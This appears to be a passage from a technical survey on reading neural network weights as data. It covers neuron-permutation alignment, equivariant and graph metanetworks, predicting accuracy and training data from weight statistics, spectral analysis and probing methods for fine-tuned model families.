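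*Git Re-Basin* is stronger evidence because it finds the reorderings. Besides weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues tried two other methods. One pairs neurons by their responses to training images. The other, which is slow, searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the halfway mixture. On handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. Weight matching did nearly as well as the slow method, although it used no data.

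On CIFAR-10, ResNets of the standard width still had a barrier after matching, but widening the layers lowered it to zero. A plausible reason is that a wide network has room for most of the useful features, so each neuron in A is more likely to have a close counterpart in B. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching two ResNet50s lowered the barrier by 67 per cent. Matching also failed early in training, with some learning rates, and on ConvNeXt, an image architecture whose design allows few reorderings.

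These failures do not refute the conjecture, because the algorithm may have missed a better reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that there are so many orderings that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. The conjecture is also limited to networks that training finds, and one of their counterexamples shows that it does not hold for every network that performs well. The task is to say whether a point in a square has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, both compute −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) on the square, which solves the task perfectly. But one applies the relu to x₁ in its first layer and the other in its second. There are only four possible orderings, and all four leave a barrier. With the neurons in their original order, all the weights on the inputs cancel halfway between the two networks, so the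 resulting network gives the same answer everywhere. Two networks that agree on every relevant input therefore need not be reorderings of each other.

Matching can also work when the training data differ. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one ResNet saw mostly the first 50 classes and the other mostly the last 50. After matching, a mixture of their weights had a lower loss on the full test set than either network, though not a higher accuracy. It still did worse than running both networks and combining their outputs.

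Reordering covers a smaller share of the symmetries in transformers, because M can be chosen freely in each head. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Theus and co-workers as extending linear mode connectivity to transformers. The wide ResNets remain the clearest evidence here that networks trained from different seeds learn features that pair up one to one, but the same can't be assumed of two arbitrary networks downloaded from a public hub.

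Alignment has two further problems as a way to prepare a whole zoo for comparison. It requires every network to have the same architecture, as Piven and colleagues note, and the choice of reference matters. When merging many networks, *Git Re-Basin* repeatedly matches one to the average of the rest, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unaligned networks is usually a poor network, and so a poor target. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

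### Teaching a program to ignore the order

Instead of reordering the networks, one can try to make the program that reads them insensitive to the order of their neurons. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues, 2026) reports that the naive approach of feeding the flat list of weights to an ordinary network performs poorly. Adding reordered copies to the training data is an obvious improvement, but a single layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion orderings, so training can include only a tiny fraction of them.

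In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such training works. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and then reconstructs the input from it. Schürholt and colleagues had trained this autoencoder on a collection of small image classifiers, with an extra loss that rewarded similar summaries for reordered copies of the same classifier. Zeng and colleagues reordered a classifier's neurons, passed the original and the reordered copy through the autoencoder, and ran both reconstructions on test images. The original and the copy compute the same function, so their reconstructions should too.

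The accuracies of the two reconstructions differed by 6.01 percentage points, about half the average difference of 12.72 points between unrelated classifiers in the zoo. The overlap in their errors (the images both got wrong as a share of those at least one got wrong) was 0.62 out of a possible 1. For copies with flipped signs, the accuracies differed by 5.82 points and the overlap was only 0.19. An inaccurate decoder cannot explain these differences, because it would still produce identical reconstructions from identical summaries. The autoencoder had learned the reordering symmetry only in part, even though its training rewarded learning it.

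### Building the symmetry in

A permutation-equivariant metanetwork has the symmetry by construction. For example, a layer might replace each bias bᵢ in a list with 2bᵢ plus the sum of all the biases. The list (1, 4, 2) sums to 7 and becomes (9, 15, 11). Swapping the first two entries gives (4, 1, 2), which becomes (15, 9, 11), so the outputs swap in the same way. Training can change the two multipliers, here 2 and 1, without breaking this property. A layer for a weight matrix works similarly, combining each weight with the totals of its row, its column, the whole matrix and the neighbouring layers. If the metanetwork must output a single value, such as a predicted accuracy, a final sum over all the neurons makes the output independent of their order.

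The early designs of this kind fitted only simple feedforward networks, as Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, observe. Graph metanetworks are more flexible. They represent the network under study as a graph, in which each neuron is a node and each weight is a label on the edge between two nodes. Piven and colleagues, who use one to generate weights, describe the computation as a repeated exchange:

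1. For each edge, a small network computes a message from the edge's label and the current descriptions of the two neurons it joins.
2. Each neuron adds up the messages from its neighbours and updates its description.
3. Each edge updates its own description in the same way.

Reordering the neurons only reorders the results, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms and the metanetwork applies the same small networks to every neuron and edge. Interchangeable neurons within a layer also start with the same positional label, while each input and output has its own. A single metanetwork can read networks of different widths and depths, which weight matching cannot do, but it needs a lot of memory. If each edge is described by 64 numbers, reading a network with a million weights requires storing 64 million numbers in every round, not counting the messages.

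### What such a metanetwork can represent

Ignoring the order of neurons restricts what a metanetwork can compute, and might rule out useful functions. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) proved that the prominent designs, whether they use equivariant layers or graphs, can approximate the same functions. The exception is one attention-based design, which matches the others under a mild condition on the biases.

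A large enough metanetwork can approximate any property that depends only on what a network computes, such as its average loss on a fixed set of images, provided that the property varies continuously with the weights and the weights stay within a bounded region. This is because a metanetwork can simulate the network on any given input. If two networks compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input, so some metanetwork can tell them apart. A general theorem then shows that metanetworks able to make these distinctions can also approximate the property.

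Other properties depend on the weights themselves, and here there are blind spots. Dayan and colleagues construct two networks with different matrix ranks that every metanetwork of this kind treats as identical. The rank is the number of independent rows in a matrix, and reordering doesn't change it. A small example shows how this can happen. Take two hidden layers of four neurons, with the following weights between them in two different networks:

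| Neuron in the second hidden layer | Weights in network 1 | Weights in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The matrix has rank 3 in network 1 and rank 2 in network 2. But in both networks, each neuron on either side of the matrix has exactly two connections of weight 1. If all the other weights and biases are the same for every neuron in a layer, the messages are the same everywhere in both graphs, and no number of rounds will distinguish the networks. The two networks also compute the same function, as the favourable result requires.

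This example depends on neurons being exactly alike. If no two neurons in the same hidden layer have the same bias, a metanetwork can in effect sort the neurons by bias, which puts every reordered copy of the network in the same order. Dayan and colleagues proved that metanetworks can then approximate any continuous property that reordering leaves unchanged, including properties of the weights that don't affect the function. They also prove a version for transformers, sorting the dimensions within attention layers by sums of absolute weights.

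Ordinary training almost never gives two neurons exactly the same bias, but rounding the biases can. Dayan and colleagues examined 60,000 small networks that each store the image of one handwritten digit. At full precision, every network had distinct biases within each layer. When they rounded the biases to 12 bits, 72.66 per cent of the networks still did, and at 8 bits only 0.62 per cent did. With 32 neurons sharing 256 possible values, a match is likely, just as two people in a classroom often share a birthday. Sorting the neurons by the size of their incoming weights as well as by bias gave a unique order in roughly 80 per cent of the 8-bit networks, but many networks at 6 bits or fewer still had ties. Heavily compressed models may therefore need a different kind of metanetwork.

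Metanetworks that output new weights are also limited by the size of the network they edit. A ReLU network of fixed size can only compute functions with a limited number of linear pieces, so an edit that makes the function more complicated may not fit into the original architecture. Dayan and colleagues used a graph metanetwork to thicken the strokes of digits stored as network weights. Letting it output eight networks and averaging their results lowered the error from 0.0196 to 0.0106.

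All of these proofs concern what some metanetwork could compute. They don't establish how many example networks training would need to find that metanetwork, and Dayan and colleagues leave this question open. The designs covered by the proofs also handle only reordering, so two copies of a network that differ in scaling are still different inputs.

### Recording responses instead

Another approach avoids the symmetries by feeding the same probe inputs to every network and comparing the outputs. The outputs are the same for reordered, rescaled and sign-flipped copies of a network, and for networks like those in the counterexample above, which perform the same computation in different layers. Han and colleagues list probing among the methods that need no explicit alignment.

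Probing also takes little compute. With 100 probes and ten output classes, 100 runs turn a network of any size into a list of 1,000 numbers. The networks can have different architectures as long as they accept the same inputs and their outputs mean the same things. Probing a middle layer is harder because its responses come in the order of that layer's neurons, which can differ between networks. Models fine-tuned from a common base largely avoid this problem, so it is practical to probe them layer by layer.

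A finite set of probes can miss differences between networks. For example, relu(x) and x agree on every positive input, so only a negative probe can distinguish them. Researchers can train the probes to detect the differences that matter for a particular prediction, but the probes then depend on the networks used to train them. Probing whole networks, like ordinary testing, depends on a choice of inputs, so it loses one advantage of studying the weights directly.

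## What can be predicted about a network from its weights alone?

The two 2020 studies that began treating weights as data got surprisingly good results without reordering any neurons. Both summarised each layer's weights with a few statistics, such as the mean and variance, which don't depend on the order of the neurons.

### Recovering the training set and other choices

For each network, Eilertsen and colleagues picked one of five image datasets at random: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 or STL-10 (both photographs of animals and vehicles). They also picked one of three optimisers, one of four initialisation methods and one of four activation functions, such as relu. Most of their 16,000 networks also differed in architecture, but 3,000 shared a single architecture with 92,868 weights, so a classifier could take all of a network's weights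 as input.

The simplest classifiers were linear support vector machines, which separate classes with flat boundaries. Their input was 480 numbers per network, made up of eight statistics for each kind of weight in each layer and eight more for the differences between neighbouring weights. The most elaborate classifier was a convolutional network with about 11 million weights of its own, which took the raw list of weights as input.

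On networks it had not seen, the convolutional classifier predicted every choice tested fairly accurately, except batch size (the number of examples per update). The linear classifiers were nearly as accurate for dataset, optimiser and activation function. They predicted the dataset less accurately when the statistics pooled all the layers.

A linear classifier gives each statistic an explicit coefficient, so Eilertsen and colleagues could see which statistics carried information about the dataset and the optimiser. The dataset showed most clearly in the largest differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters. A filter with sharp differences responds to sharp edges, so this statistic is close to a property of the training images. Information about the optimiser was mostly in the biases of the convolutional layers.

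Classifiers trained on only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 per cent of an average network, could still recover much of the training recipe. The dataset was easier to identify from the convolutional layers than from the later, fully connected ones. Signs of the initialisation method faded fastest in the first and last layers, which suggests that these layers move away from their starting weights sooner than the middle ones.

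Identifying a network's training dataset from its weights gets harder as the number of candidate datasets grows. *MLDS* (2021) classified networks by which of several automata (simple rule-following machines) had produced their training data. With five candidates and 1,000 example networks for each, the best classifiers were right 99 to 100 per cent of the time. With 100 candidates, the best was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. One method that had been nearly perfect with five candidates was right 5 per cent of the time with 100.

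### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 networks on each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every network had 4,970 weights and trained for 86 passes over its data. They were poor classifiers by the standards of the time, and the best reached 56 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Fifty-six numbers describe each network: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the connection weights in each of its four layers, and the same seven statistics for the biases in each layer. The best predictor was usually a gradient-boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.

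They scored predictions with R², which is 1 minus the predictor's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. These are the scores for predicting the test accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Input to the predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Learning rate alone | 0.015 |
| 7 statistics of the whole weight vector | 0.914 |
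| All 7 training settings, without the weights | 0.934 |
| 14 statistics of the last layer | 0.941 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.970 |
| 56 statistics, layer by layer | 0.984 |

On the other three datasets, predictors given the 56 statistics scored between 0.986 and 0.993. They did better than predictors given all the weights, even though the statistics are computed from those weights. Computing a quartile requires sorting the weights, which is presumably hard for a predictor to learn from 15,000 examples.

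The third row of the table is the important comparison. The recipe alone predicts accuracy well, leaving 6.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, while the weight statistics leave 1.6 per cent. This gap may only mean that it is easier to learn to predict accuracy from the weights than from the recipe. It doesn't prove that the weights contain extra information, because the recipe, the training data and the random seed together determine the accuracy exactly.

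A high R² is also easier to get on a zoo with many failed networks, and many accuracies in this one were around 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimiser included a strong group and a group near chance. Biases in this zoo start at zero, and the largest bias in the last layer was above 0.1 in every strong network and below 0.1 in every network near chance. Some of the 0.984 therefore comes from detecting networks that never started learning, which is less impressive than ranking good ones.

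Randomly shuffling all the connection weights within each layer can fool this predictor. The shuffle will almost certainly reduce the network to guessing, but it changes none of the 56 statistics, so the predicted accuracy stays the same. The predictor works on ordinarily trained networks, where these statistics correlate with accuracy, but it doesn't work out what the network computes. The version that used all 4,970 weights was not much more sensitive to order. Permuting parameters within the convolutional layers changed its predictions by less than five percentage points on average.

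Unterthiner and colleagues then applied their predictors, without adjustment, to networks trained on the other datasets. The predicted accuracies were often far off because some datasets are much harder than others, so the researchers scored how well the predictors ranked the networks. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of networks that a predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Tau was 0.85 to 0.93 on the dataset that the predictor was trained on and 0.60 to 0.80 on the others. A tau of 0.60 means that about 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

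A harder test used 216 much larger ResNets trained on colour images from CIFAR-10. Only the last layer's 14 statistics could be compared across the two architectures. Tau was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths of ResNet, so the predictions put between 64 and 80 per cent of pairs in the right order. The prediction carries over to some extent, but ranking the ResNets by their accuracy on their own training images did better, with a tau of 0.64 to 0.83.

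*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) reports partial success in using weight statistics to predict the curvature of the loss around a trained network and the similarity between networks' internal responses.

### The spectrum of a layer

These methods need thousands of trained networks to learn from, but spectral methods don't, because random matrix theory predicts the distribution of an untrained layer's singular values.

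Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the best-known method of this kind. They work with the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of W. For a random matrix, the eigenvalues stop at a sharp upper edge. Martin and Mahoney argued that in large, well-trained networks they instead thin out gradually, in a heavy tail that roughly follows a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

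Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues near λ, and the exponent α measures how quickly they thin out as λ grows. The number of eigenvalues above a given value λ is proportional to λ^(−(α−1)). Suppose 160 eigenvalues are above 1. If α = 3, each doubling of λ divides the count by four, so 40 are above 2 and 10 are above 4. If α = 5, each doubling divides it by sixteen, so 10 are above 2 and probably none or one is above 4. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, so the layer stretches its input far more in a few directions than in the rest. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change α, so α describes the shape of the spectrum, not the size of the weights.

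Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavy tail as a sign that training has built strong correlations into the layer. They typically find α between about 2 and 6 in good models, and they average it over the layers to score the whole network. Unterthiner and colleagues cite this work as independent support for their own because these statistics correlated well with the performance of leading vision and language models. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2021), Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared many public models. Scores based on α ranked models within a family well and helped to identify badly trained ones, which measures of weight size often failed to do.

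Later tests were less favourable. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the largest singular values of trained networks do not generally follow a power law. One can still fit an α to such a spectrum, but it only roughly summarises the shape.

Martin and Mahoney themselves found another problem when they analysed networks from a contest on predicting generalisation. The shape of the spectrum tracked accuracy well among networks of the same depth, but could track it poorly when they pooled networks of different depths. Measures of weight size did the opposite. A correlation across a mixed set of public models may therefore not hold within a single architecture, and vice versa.

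### Learned summaries of weights

A neural network can be trained to summarize another network's weights, so that researchers don't have to choose statistics by hand. In 2021 Schürholt and co-workers did this with an autoencoder, adding a contrastive loss to the usual reconstruction loss. They made two altered copies of each network, for instance by reordering its neurons or setting some weights to zero. The contrastive loss trains the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that produces the summaries, to give the two copies similar summaries and other networks different ones.

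Neither loss uses labels such as accuracy or dataset. Once the encoder is trained, a researcher fits a linear formula that predicts the property of interest from the encoder's summaries. Schürholt reports that this works for a network's performance, how far its training has progressed and some of its training settings.

The first version processed a whole network at once, which limited it to small networks. Its 2024 successor, SANE, splits the weights into short pieces called tokens and processes them with a transformer, a few hundred at a time. It then averages the summaries of all the tokens into one vector for the network, whatever the network's size. SANE can therefore handle a ResNet-18, an image network with about 12 million weights, although the SANE model used for it had about 865 million.

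SANE still needed a zoo of networks with the same architecture. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement. It used vision models from Hugging Face, the largest public hub, with 2,000 for training and another 200 for validation. The collection holds 171 billion weights. About 42 per cent of the models are transformers and 22 per cent are convolutional, but for nearly a third the architecture cannot be determined from the name. Half of the models have no indication of their training data.

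Three changes made this possible:

- SANE had balanced the layers by rescaling the loss layer by layer, which requires every network to have the same layers. Falk and colleagues rescale over each batch of tokens instead.
- They pack the weights into tokens more tightly, so that less memory goes on padding.
- They mark each token's position with a fixed formula, because a learned table of positions would have become too large.

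They also gave up on reordering neurons during training because, without reliable information about a model's architecture, they could not tell which reorderings would preserve its function.

Falk and colleagues tested the summaries by using them to predict properties of ResNet-18s from a standard zoo. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the encoder trained on undocumented Hugging Face models predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.92 for an encoder trained on the CIFAR-10 zoo itself. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.92 and 0.96. The Hugging Face encoder was worse in every comparison, but its summaries were still predictive.

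These scores for predicting accuracy could largely reflect how long each network had trained. According to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the ResNet-18s in its zoo differ only in their random seed. The networks compared were checkpoints from seven points in training, between the first and the twenty-fifth pass over the data. Accuracy normally rises over that period, so training time presumably explains most of the variation in accuracy. The same summaries predicted the number of passes with an R² of 0.95 to 0.997. The test therefore does not show how well the summaries would rank finished networks.

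All the test networks had the same architecture, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the predictions would work for other architectures. Falk and colleagues did use the decoder to produce starting weights for 25 architectures. Networks with these weights performed at or slightly above chance before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning they beat networks trained from scratch for just as long.

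Graph metanetworks accept networks of any size, but they don't necessarily predict the properties of larger ones well. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) reports that earlier designs had only limited success on networks slightly wider than those they were trained on. It proposes changes that help on wider networks and leaves deeper networks to future work.

### Metanetworks for interpretability

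Accuracy and training settings are usually already recorded, so predicting them is of limited use to someone who wants to know what a model does. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained metanetworks to detect whether an image classifier contains planted behaviour, and to take the weights of a small transformer and write out the program it runs. These more ambitious tasks inspired Atkinson.

The second task uses Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs directly into transformer weights. The correct answer is therefore known for every example, which is rare in interpretability. But these weights come from a compiler rather than from training, so success on this task is weak evidence that trained weights are equally readable.

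Atkinson's own metanetwork named the category that a partly retrained image classifier had learned to recognise. It had about 400 million weights and took about 400,000 of the classifier's weights as input. At first it overfitted, and the right category was among its ten best guesses for only 47 per cent of new networks. Atkinson then added up to 400 reordered copies of each training network, which raised the figure to 86.2 per cent.

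He also tested it on classifiers trained to recognise two categories instead of one. If the metanetwork had learned to identify what weights detect in general, its top two predictions should have been those two categories. They included at least one of them for 28.8 per cent of the networks and both for 1.4 per cent. Chance would give 0.4 per cent and almost zero, so some information carried over. Still, the drop from 71.3 per cent on the original task is large for what seems a small change.

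In a preliminary experiment on text, the metanetwork had to distinguish two kinds of small recurrent network, each with 5,000 weights. One kind had learned to accept any string made up only of the letter a, and the other accepted such strings only if their length was even. The metanetwork succeeded, but it needed a lot of examples for a choice between two known rules. Its average squared error was still 0.72 after 60,000 networks and fell to 0.08 only after 120,000.

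### Is it the data that the classifier detects?

A classifier that correctly identifies a network's training set may have detected only the training recipe, as with the cat and dog detectors. Training length and accuracy can also reveal the training set.

Choosing the settings at random, as Eilertsen and colleagues did, is the standard way to keep them independent of the dataset. This protection was incomplete because they later removed the networks that had failed to learn. The cut-off was 25 per cent accuracy for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, 50 per cent for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, and 80 per cent for MNIST. Training failed more often on the photographs, and particularly often with difficult settings, such as giving every weight the same starting value. A remaining network with difficult settings was therefore probably more likely to have been trained on an easy dataset. Eilertsen and colleagues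 balanced the classes that each convolutional classifier had to tell apart, but this does not make the settings and dataset independent again.

Training length is harder to separate from the dataset. STL-10 has 5,000 training images and MNIST has 55,000, so with the same batch size, one pass over MNIST takes eleven times as many updates. Eilertsen and colleagues trained each network for at least 20 passes, then stopped according to its accuracy on held-out images, and training lengths varied widely. The distance the weights moved from their starting values could therefore help identify the dataset without revealing anything about the images.

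*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) avoids most of this problem. Its 1,200 networks follow twelve recipes, which combine four amounts of training data with three learning rates. Every run makes exactly 10,560 updates, so networks with less data don't get fewer updates. However, the zoo uses the weights from the point in each run with the lowest validation loss. If networks with little data reach that point sooner, the saved weights will still differ in training length. For models fine-tuned from one base, *WARP* (2026) reports that its estimates of the training mixture are robust to the stage of training.

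Accuracy could also reveal the dataset. In Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo, most MNIST networks were above 60 per cent accurate and no CIFAR-10 network was, so anyone who knew a network's accuracy could usually tell which of the two datasets it was trained on. This effect may be smaller in practice. Their predictors ranked networks from a new dataset fairly well but misjudged the actual accuracies, which suggests that the weight statistics reflect how successful a run was for its dataset, not the accuracy itself.

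Some clues come from the data but are shallow. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are grey, and Eilertsen and colleagues copied the grey values into three colour channels to match the colour photographs in the other datasets. Under the update rule for a first layer, the weights for red, green and blue then receive nearly identical updates, which colour photographs would not produce. A classifier could use this difference to tell grey datasets from colour ones without any information about digits or clothes.

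Another possible shortcut is batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's outputs and stores running averages of them. Those averages are direct records of the data, and Eilertsen and colleagues included them in the weight vector. In a preliminary experiment, they removed these values and the biases before testing their classifiers on short stretches of weights. Performance hardly changed, so the connection weights held most of the information those classifiers used.

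Atkinson's experiment controls for more of these problems than the others. All his networks start from the same pretrained model and are trained by the same procedure on the same collection of photographs. They differ only in their random seed and the category they learn to recognise. Some categories are easier to recognise than others, so a network's accuracy could still give some clue to its category, but that single number could hardly identify the right one of a thousand categories 71.3 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence that the weights contain information about the task itself, although his shuffling test suggests that some of this information is in simple statistics.

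When the classifier is a large language model, its general knowledge is a further confound. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that this knowledge includes which public datasets are popular. The model may name the right dataset because it is a likely guess, so a correct answer alone does not show that the model interpreted the weights.

A more direct test would train a classifier on networks from some recipes and score it on networks from recipes it had never seen. Eilertsen and colleagues drew their training and test networks from the same ranges of settings, and Atkinson used one recipe throughout, so neither study shows whether a dataset can still be recognised after the recipe changes. The nearest evidence comes from predicting accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor ranked networks by accuracy much less reliably when it was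 tested on ResNets that differed from the networks it was trained on in recipe, architecture and use of colour. Because all three changed at once, the result cannot show how much of the decline was due to the recipe.

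## What do the weight changes made by fine-tuning reveal?

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are much easier to compare than separately trained networks, because their neurons start in the same order and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to move a feature to a different neuron. Subtracting the base model's weights from each model also leaves only what fine-tuning changed.

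For example, suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model and becomes 0.503 in one fine-tuned model and 0.498 in another. The two fine-tuned weights differ by 1 per cent. Subtracting the base weight leaves changes of 0.003 and −0.002, which have opposite signs.

### Families of models

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia et al., 2024) groups models into Model Trees. Each tree consists of a base model, called the root, and every model fine-tuned from it, directly or through other fine-tuned models. All the models in a tree have the same architecture, but models with the same architecture can belong to different trees. For example, MAE and DINO are vision transformers with the same layers, but they were pretrained separately, so each is the root of its own tree.

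Most public models seem to belong to a few large trees. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face that came with information about their pretraining. Twenty trees contained half of these models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 members contained over 70 per cent. The count excludes models with no stated origin, for which a weight-reading tool would be most useful.

To test whether a shared start matters, Horwitz and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 image categories in CIFAR-100 and trained 1,000 small networks, each on a random 25 of the 50. Half of the networks started from separate random weights, and the other half started from a single network that had made one pass over images from 25 other categories. The researchers then used a linear classifier to predict from each network's weights which categories it had learned. Guessing would be right half the time.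 The classifier was right 84.4 per cent of the time for networks with a shared start and 50.2 per cent of the time for the others.

Adding training networks from other trees made the predictions worse. Accuracy on one tree was 84.4 per cent with 350 training networks from that tree. It fell to 75.2 per cent when the training set also included networks from a second tree, and to 68.6 per cent with a third. A linear classifier has one coefficient for each position in the weight vector, but the same position belongs to unrelated neurons in different trees.

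The networks with a shared start also had some pretraining, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shared start from that of pretraining. Starting all the networks from the same random weights might have worked just as well.

### Adapters as weight differences

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but people often train a LoRA adapter instead. For a layer whose weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, the adapter's two thin matrices are B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64. Training adjusts only A and B, and the adapted layer uses

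W + αBA

where α is a fixed scaling factor. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

An adapter of rank 1 is simple enough to read by hand. B is a single column b, and A is a single row a. For an input h, the adapter adds α(a·h)b to the layer's output. If α = 1, a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (2, 1), the input (3, 5, 1) gives a·h = 2, so the adapter adds (4, 2). For any input, this adapter adds (2, 1) multiplied by the difference between the input's first and third entries. But in a real model, it is rarely obvious what the directions a and b stand for.

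The product αBA is the weight difference, so there is no need to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones. Its rank is at most r, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the change.

### Probing a single layer

A linear classifier that reads a whole layer needs a coefficient for every combination of weight and label, which can mean more than a billion coefficients. Horwitz and colleagues designed a smaller metanetwork called ProbeX, which feeds learned probes into one hidden layer. It computes

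y = T · Σ Mₗ relu(VᵀWuₗ)

with one term for each probe uₗ. The product Wuₗ is the layer's response to the probe. V compresses the response and is the same for all probes, while Mₗ is a small matrix specific to one probe. T turns the sum into a score for each label. Training sets the probes and all three kinds of matrix together. Nobody has to run the rest of the network, and training takes less than ten minutes on a small graphics processor.

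They tested ProbeX on Model Jungle, a collection of 14,000 models they built for the purpose. It includes 4,000 image classifiers from four trees. One tree has a ResNet as its root, and the others have vision transformers: MAE, DINO and a transformer pretrained on labelled images. Each classifier learned to recognise a random 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, and the metanetwork must predict, for each of the 100, whether the classifier learned it. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The training settings also vary at random between classifiers, so the categories can't be inferred from them.

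ProbeX was right on 84.2 per cent of these decisions for the ResNets and 70.5 per cent for the DINO models. A linear classifier that took the whole layer as input scored 71.3 and 61.4 per cent, although it had at least 25 times as many parameters. Each category makes up 2 per cent of a fine-tuned model's training data, so it leaves a fairly faint trace in the weights.

### What a linear response misses

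ProbeX responds only to the part of the weights that its probes reach. For example, if two layers with a single output each have weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), the probe (1, 0) produces a response of 1 from both. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, proved that some different layers produce identical responses whenever there are fewer independent probes than inputs to the layer.

Their method, MVProbe, adds responses that involve the Gram matrix from the Neural Feature Ansatz. For the two layers above, WᵀWu is (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second, so the same probe now distinguishes them. MVProbe combines four views of a layer, each with its own probes:

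Wu₁, Wᵀu₂, WWᵀu₃ and WᵀWu₄

The first two treat the layer's inputs and outputs equally, and the other two record how similar its rows or columns are to one another. MVProbe rescales each set of responses to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because otherwise the Gram responses could outweigh the others.

In Heo and colleagues' experiments, MVProbe reached 92.2 per cent on the ResNets, compared with 87.2 per cent for a version of ProbeX with four times the usual number of probes. But MVProbe reached 90.4 per cent using only the first view, which is the one ProbeX uses, so more than half of the improvement came from something other than the additional views, presumably the rescaling or other details of the design. The additional views mattered more on the transformer pretrained with labels, where MVProbe scored 89.1 per cent with the first view alone, below the enlarged ProbeX at 90.3 per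 cent, and 92.3 per cent with all four views.

### Subtracting the base model

Shin and colleagues kept MVProbe's design and changed what goes into it. If W₀ is the base model's version of the layer, their displacement probe replaces W with W − W₀ and replaces each Gram matrix with its change, for example WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀. Writing Δ for W − W₀, that last change is

W₀ᵀΔ + ΔᵀW₀ + ΔᵀΔ

so it still depends on the base model. It records how the new weights line up with the old ones as well as how far the weights moved.

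A refined version subtracts a learned matrix W\* instead of W₀. W\* starts as the average of the fine-tuned models in the tree, which removes any change that they all share, and training then adjusts it along with the probes. Shin and colleagues ran the older methods again next to their own. These are the percentages of correct decisions on Model Jungle:

| Method | ResNet | Transformer pretrained with labels | MAE | DINO |
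|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of the weights | 65.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ProbeX, four times the probes | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| MVProbe | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Displacement probe | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Refined displacement probe | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

Baseline scores vary depending on who runs them. Heo and colleagues reported 55.2 per cent for simple statistics on the ResNets, about ten points lower than in these runs.

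Subtracting the base weights W₀ cannot add information, because they are the same for every model in a tree. For the first view, it shifts every response by the same amount, since (W − W₀)u = Wu − W₀u. The gain must come from making the existing information easier to learn from. This is probably because the raw response is mostly W₀u, so the part specific to each model remains very small after rescaling. If the base is subtracted first, rescaling magnifies the specific part.

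The control experiments fit this explanation. Subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size as W₀ left accuracy on the ResNets at 91.2 per cent. Shin and colleagues also added a learnable shift to MVProbe's responses. This shift could in principle have learned to cancel the base model, but when it started at zero, accuracy was still 91.1 per cent. The refined probe needed only six probes per view to match what MVProbe achieved with 128.

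The ResNet scores in the table come from different layers, because each method used the layer that suited it best. A comparison at a single layer shows nearly the same improvement, from 91.7 to 96.5 per cent.

The DINO models are an exception. Subtracting the base weights left accuracy on them unchanged at 77.9 per cent, and when Shin and colleagues tested the Gram views separately, it made those views less accurate. Only the learned reference improved accuracy, by just over one percentage point. It is unclear why the traces in these models are harder to read.

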